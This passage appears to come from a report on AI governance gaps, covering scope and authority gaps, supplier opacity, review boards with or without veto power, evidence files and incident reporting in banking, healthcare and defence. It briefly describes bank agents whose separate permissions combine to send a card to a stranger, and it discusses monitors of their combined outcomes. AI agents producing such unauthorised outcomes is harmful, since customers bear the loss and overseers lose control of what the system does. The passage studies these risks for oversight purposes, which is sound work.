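
A scope gap occurs when a system falls between sets of rules, or when its supplier withholds the evidence needed to check it. For example, American guidance on banks' models leaves out generative AI, and hundreds of hospitals used a sepsis model without FDA authorisation. Rules usually apply to a category, such as medical devices or autonomous weapons, so a system outside every category can go unreviewed even if the people responsible for each one do their job properly.

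De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues warn that individually valid permissions can add up to an action that nobody authorised. For example, one bank agent may be allowed to update a customer's address, and another to send replacement cards to the address on file. Together they could send a card to a stranger without either exceeding its permissions.

Many suppliers cause a different problem by keeping their code and training data secret. Even a willing supplier may lack information needed for a bias audit. Deng and colleagues describe cases where the company that built a model can't access data about its users, while the company that uses it knows little about its design. An audit may need both, so neither company may be able to do one alone.

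Outsiders also cannot easily see how far governance extends. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) examined the regulatory filings of 100 of the largest American money managers. Of the 75 that disclosed some use of AI, only 24 disclosed a formal policy for governing it. The other 51 may have policies that they did not disclose.

To find scope gaps, a deployer can list the rules that might apply to each system and, for each rule judged not to apply, record who made that decision and which safeguard replaces the rule. Before signing a supplier's contract, it can check whether the information the contract guarantees is enough to answer a specific question, such as why the model refused a particular test applicant. Agents that share data or tools also need to be tested as a group.

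### The authority gap

An authority gap exists when the people who find a fault in a system cannot stop its release or use. An explanation may reveal the fault, a test may confirm it and the ethics committee may record it, yet the organisation still deploys the system. Managers can see the problems a delay causes and attribute them to the person who asked for it, but nobody sees the harm the delay prevents.

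More than 120 of the 161 studies in Deng and colleagues' review reported that technology companies gave responsible AI work a lower priority than other AI development. Product teams often set deadlines that left too little time for serious tests of fairness or privacy, and leaders resisted work that would cost money or delay a launch. Some companies have review boards, but these are still fairly rare and often lack clear authority.

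The same review found progress in studies from 2023 onwards, with companies more often having specialist staff, established fairness tests and formal policies. An organisation can therefore have all the visible parts of governance and still leave the decision with the product manager.

These counts describe studies rather than companies. Most of the studies relied on interviews, only two ran controlled experiments, and only nine included participants from Asia. People who agree to talk about responsible AI may also be unusually frustrated with how little influence they have.

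*Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (Frimpong, 2026) compares Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft and argues that competition can reduce the influence of ethical oversight even where the formal structures remain. Its evidence is weaker because it comes from published documents and reports, which can show that a company released a product despite objections, but rarely whether the objections were sound or what the company changed in response.

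*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 developers of advanced AI on how they govern risk, and the median score was 20%. Seven of the 12 scored 10% or less for having people who can challenge management's decisions, and seven scored zero for internal audits of AI risk. A company could have such checks without describing them in its framework, but a customer would have no way to rely on them.

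Nearly all of this evidence is about companies that build AI. Banks have a longer tradition of independent validation, and hospitals have clinicians with their own professional duties, so authority gaps may be smaller in both. Few studies appear to examine whether hospital AI committees can stop a model in practice. In defence, cuts to the Pentagon's test office have left fewer independent people who could find faults.

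A deployer can check its authority gap by counting how often reviewers have stopped or delayed a system. If a tenth of systems have a serious fault, the chance that 40 in a row have none is about 1.5%, assuming faults are independent. A record of 40 reviews with no stops or delays therefore suggests that reviewers are missing faults or cannot act on them. The deployer can also run a drill in which the named person suspends a low-risk system without asking permission, and record how long it takes.

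### What organisations have tried

The simplest remedy for version gaps is to keep one evidence file for each version of a system. For a credit model, the file would contain the version number, the explanation method and its comparison population, the test results for each group, and the approval. The software would not run any version whose file was incomplete.

Companies have tried looser forms of documentation, with mixed results. Deng and colleagues report that documentation has become more standardised and that some companies include it in staff performance targets. But staff still struggle to keep documents up to date as models change, and it is often unclear who owns the documents. Some fear that documentation has become a box-ticking exercise. If a file blocked unapproved versions of a model, staff could not ignore an outdated document, though they could still fill the file with poor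 evidence.

*Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes an attempt to close the translation gap at a start-up. Before a joint workshop, one governance officer had worked alone to translate legal requirements into technical language. The workshop made this work visible to everyone else, but it gave no one more time for it, and the officer remained responsible for compliance. Seven of the eight respondents to a later survey agreed that governance competed with product improvements for time and resources. Better communication can help staff understand what a principle requires, but organisations still have to fund the tests.

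Another proposal is to test explanation stability and fairness together. After each retraining, a bank could run the old and new models on the same 1,000 past applicants and count how many decisions and main reasons changed in each group. If 5% of main reasons changed overall but 20% changed for applicants under 25, the bank would know to investigate the results for that group.

In *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift*, John (2025) retrained models year by year on lending data covering 2015 to 2024 and adjusted the SHAP explanations as the population of borrowers changed. He reports that the adjusted explanations were much more stable over time and that differences between demographic groups fell, with no loss of accuracy. The dataset was built to resemble real lending, so the results may not carry over to a real bank.

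More stable explanations are not always better. In the retrained loan model, the main reason changed because the model changed, and an explanation that stayed the same would have been false. A joint test should therefore flag changes for someone to investigate, rather than give the best score to the method whose explanations change least. The fairness result needs similar care because John's method includes different decision thresholds for different demographic groups, which could expose an American lender to a claim of disparate treatment.

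de la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues propose monitoring the combined results of all of a bank's agents. In one of their simulations, a monitor that compared overall outcomes with expected ones raised the alarm earlier than a monitor that waited for a prohibited outcome. They constructed the scenario for that purpose, and they do not claim that the method works in a real bank. It would also have costs, because false alarms would interrupt lending.

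The obvious remedy for the authority gap is to give a named person the power to halt a system. The review boards that Deng and colleagues describe are only a partial trial of this idea because many lack that power, so their record provides little evidence of how well a board with a real veto would perform. The automatic cut-outs and rapid withdrawal that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest for banks are also untested proposals. A veto could be misused too, for instance by a cautious reviewer who blocks a sepsis alarm that would save lives. The person who halts a system should therefore have to give written reasons, and someone outside the project should review them within days.

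Incident reporting has spread further. Deng and colleagues found that companies increasingly record failures and user complaints, and that some teams use these records in audits. If an applicant proves that a debt belongs to someone else, for example, a bank could turn her file into a permanent test that every later version of its system has to pass. Wider adoption doesn't show that reporting works, though, and the review notes that AI development lacks the structured incident investigations of other safety-critical industries. Reports also come only from people who know that something went wrong and are able to report it, so deployers need to investigate a random sample of unreported cases as well.
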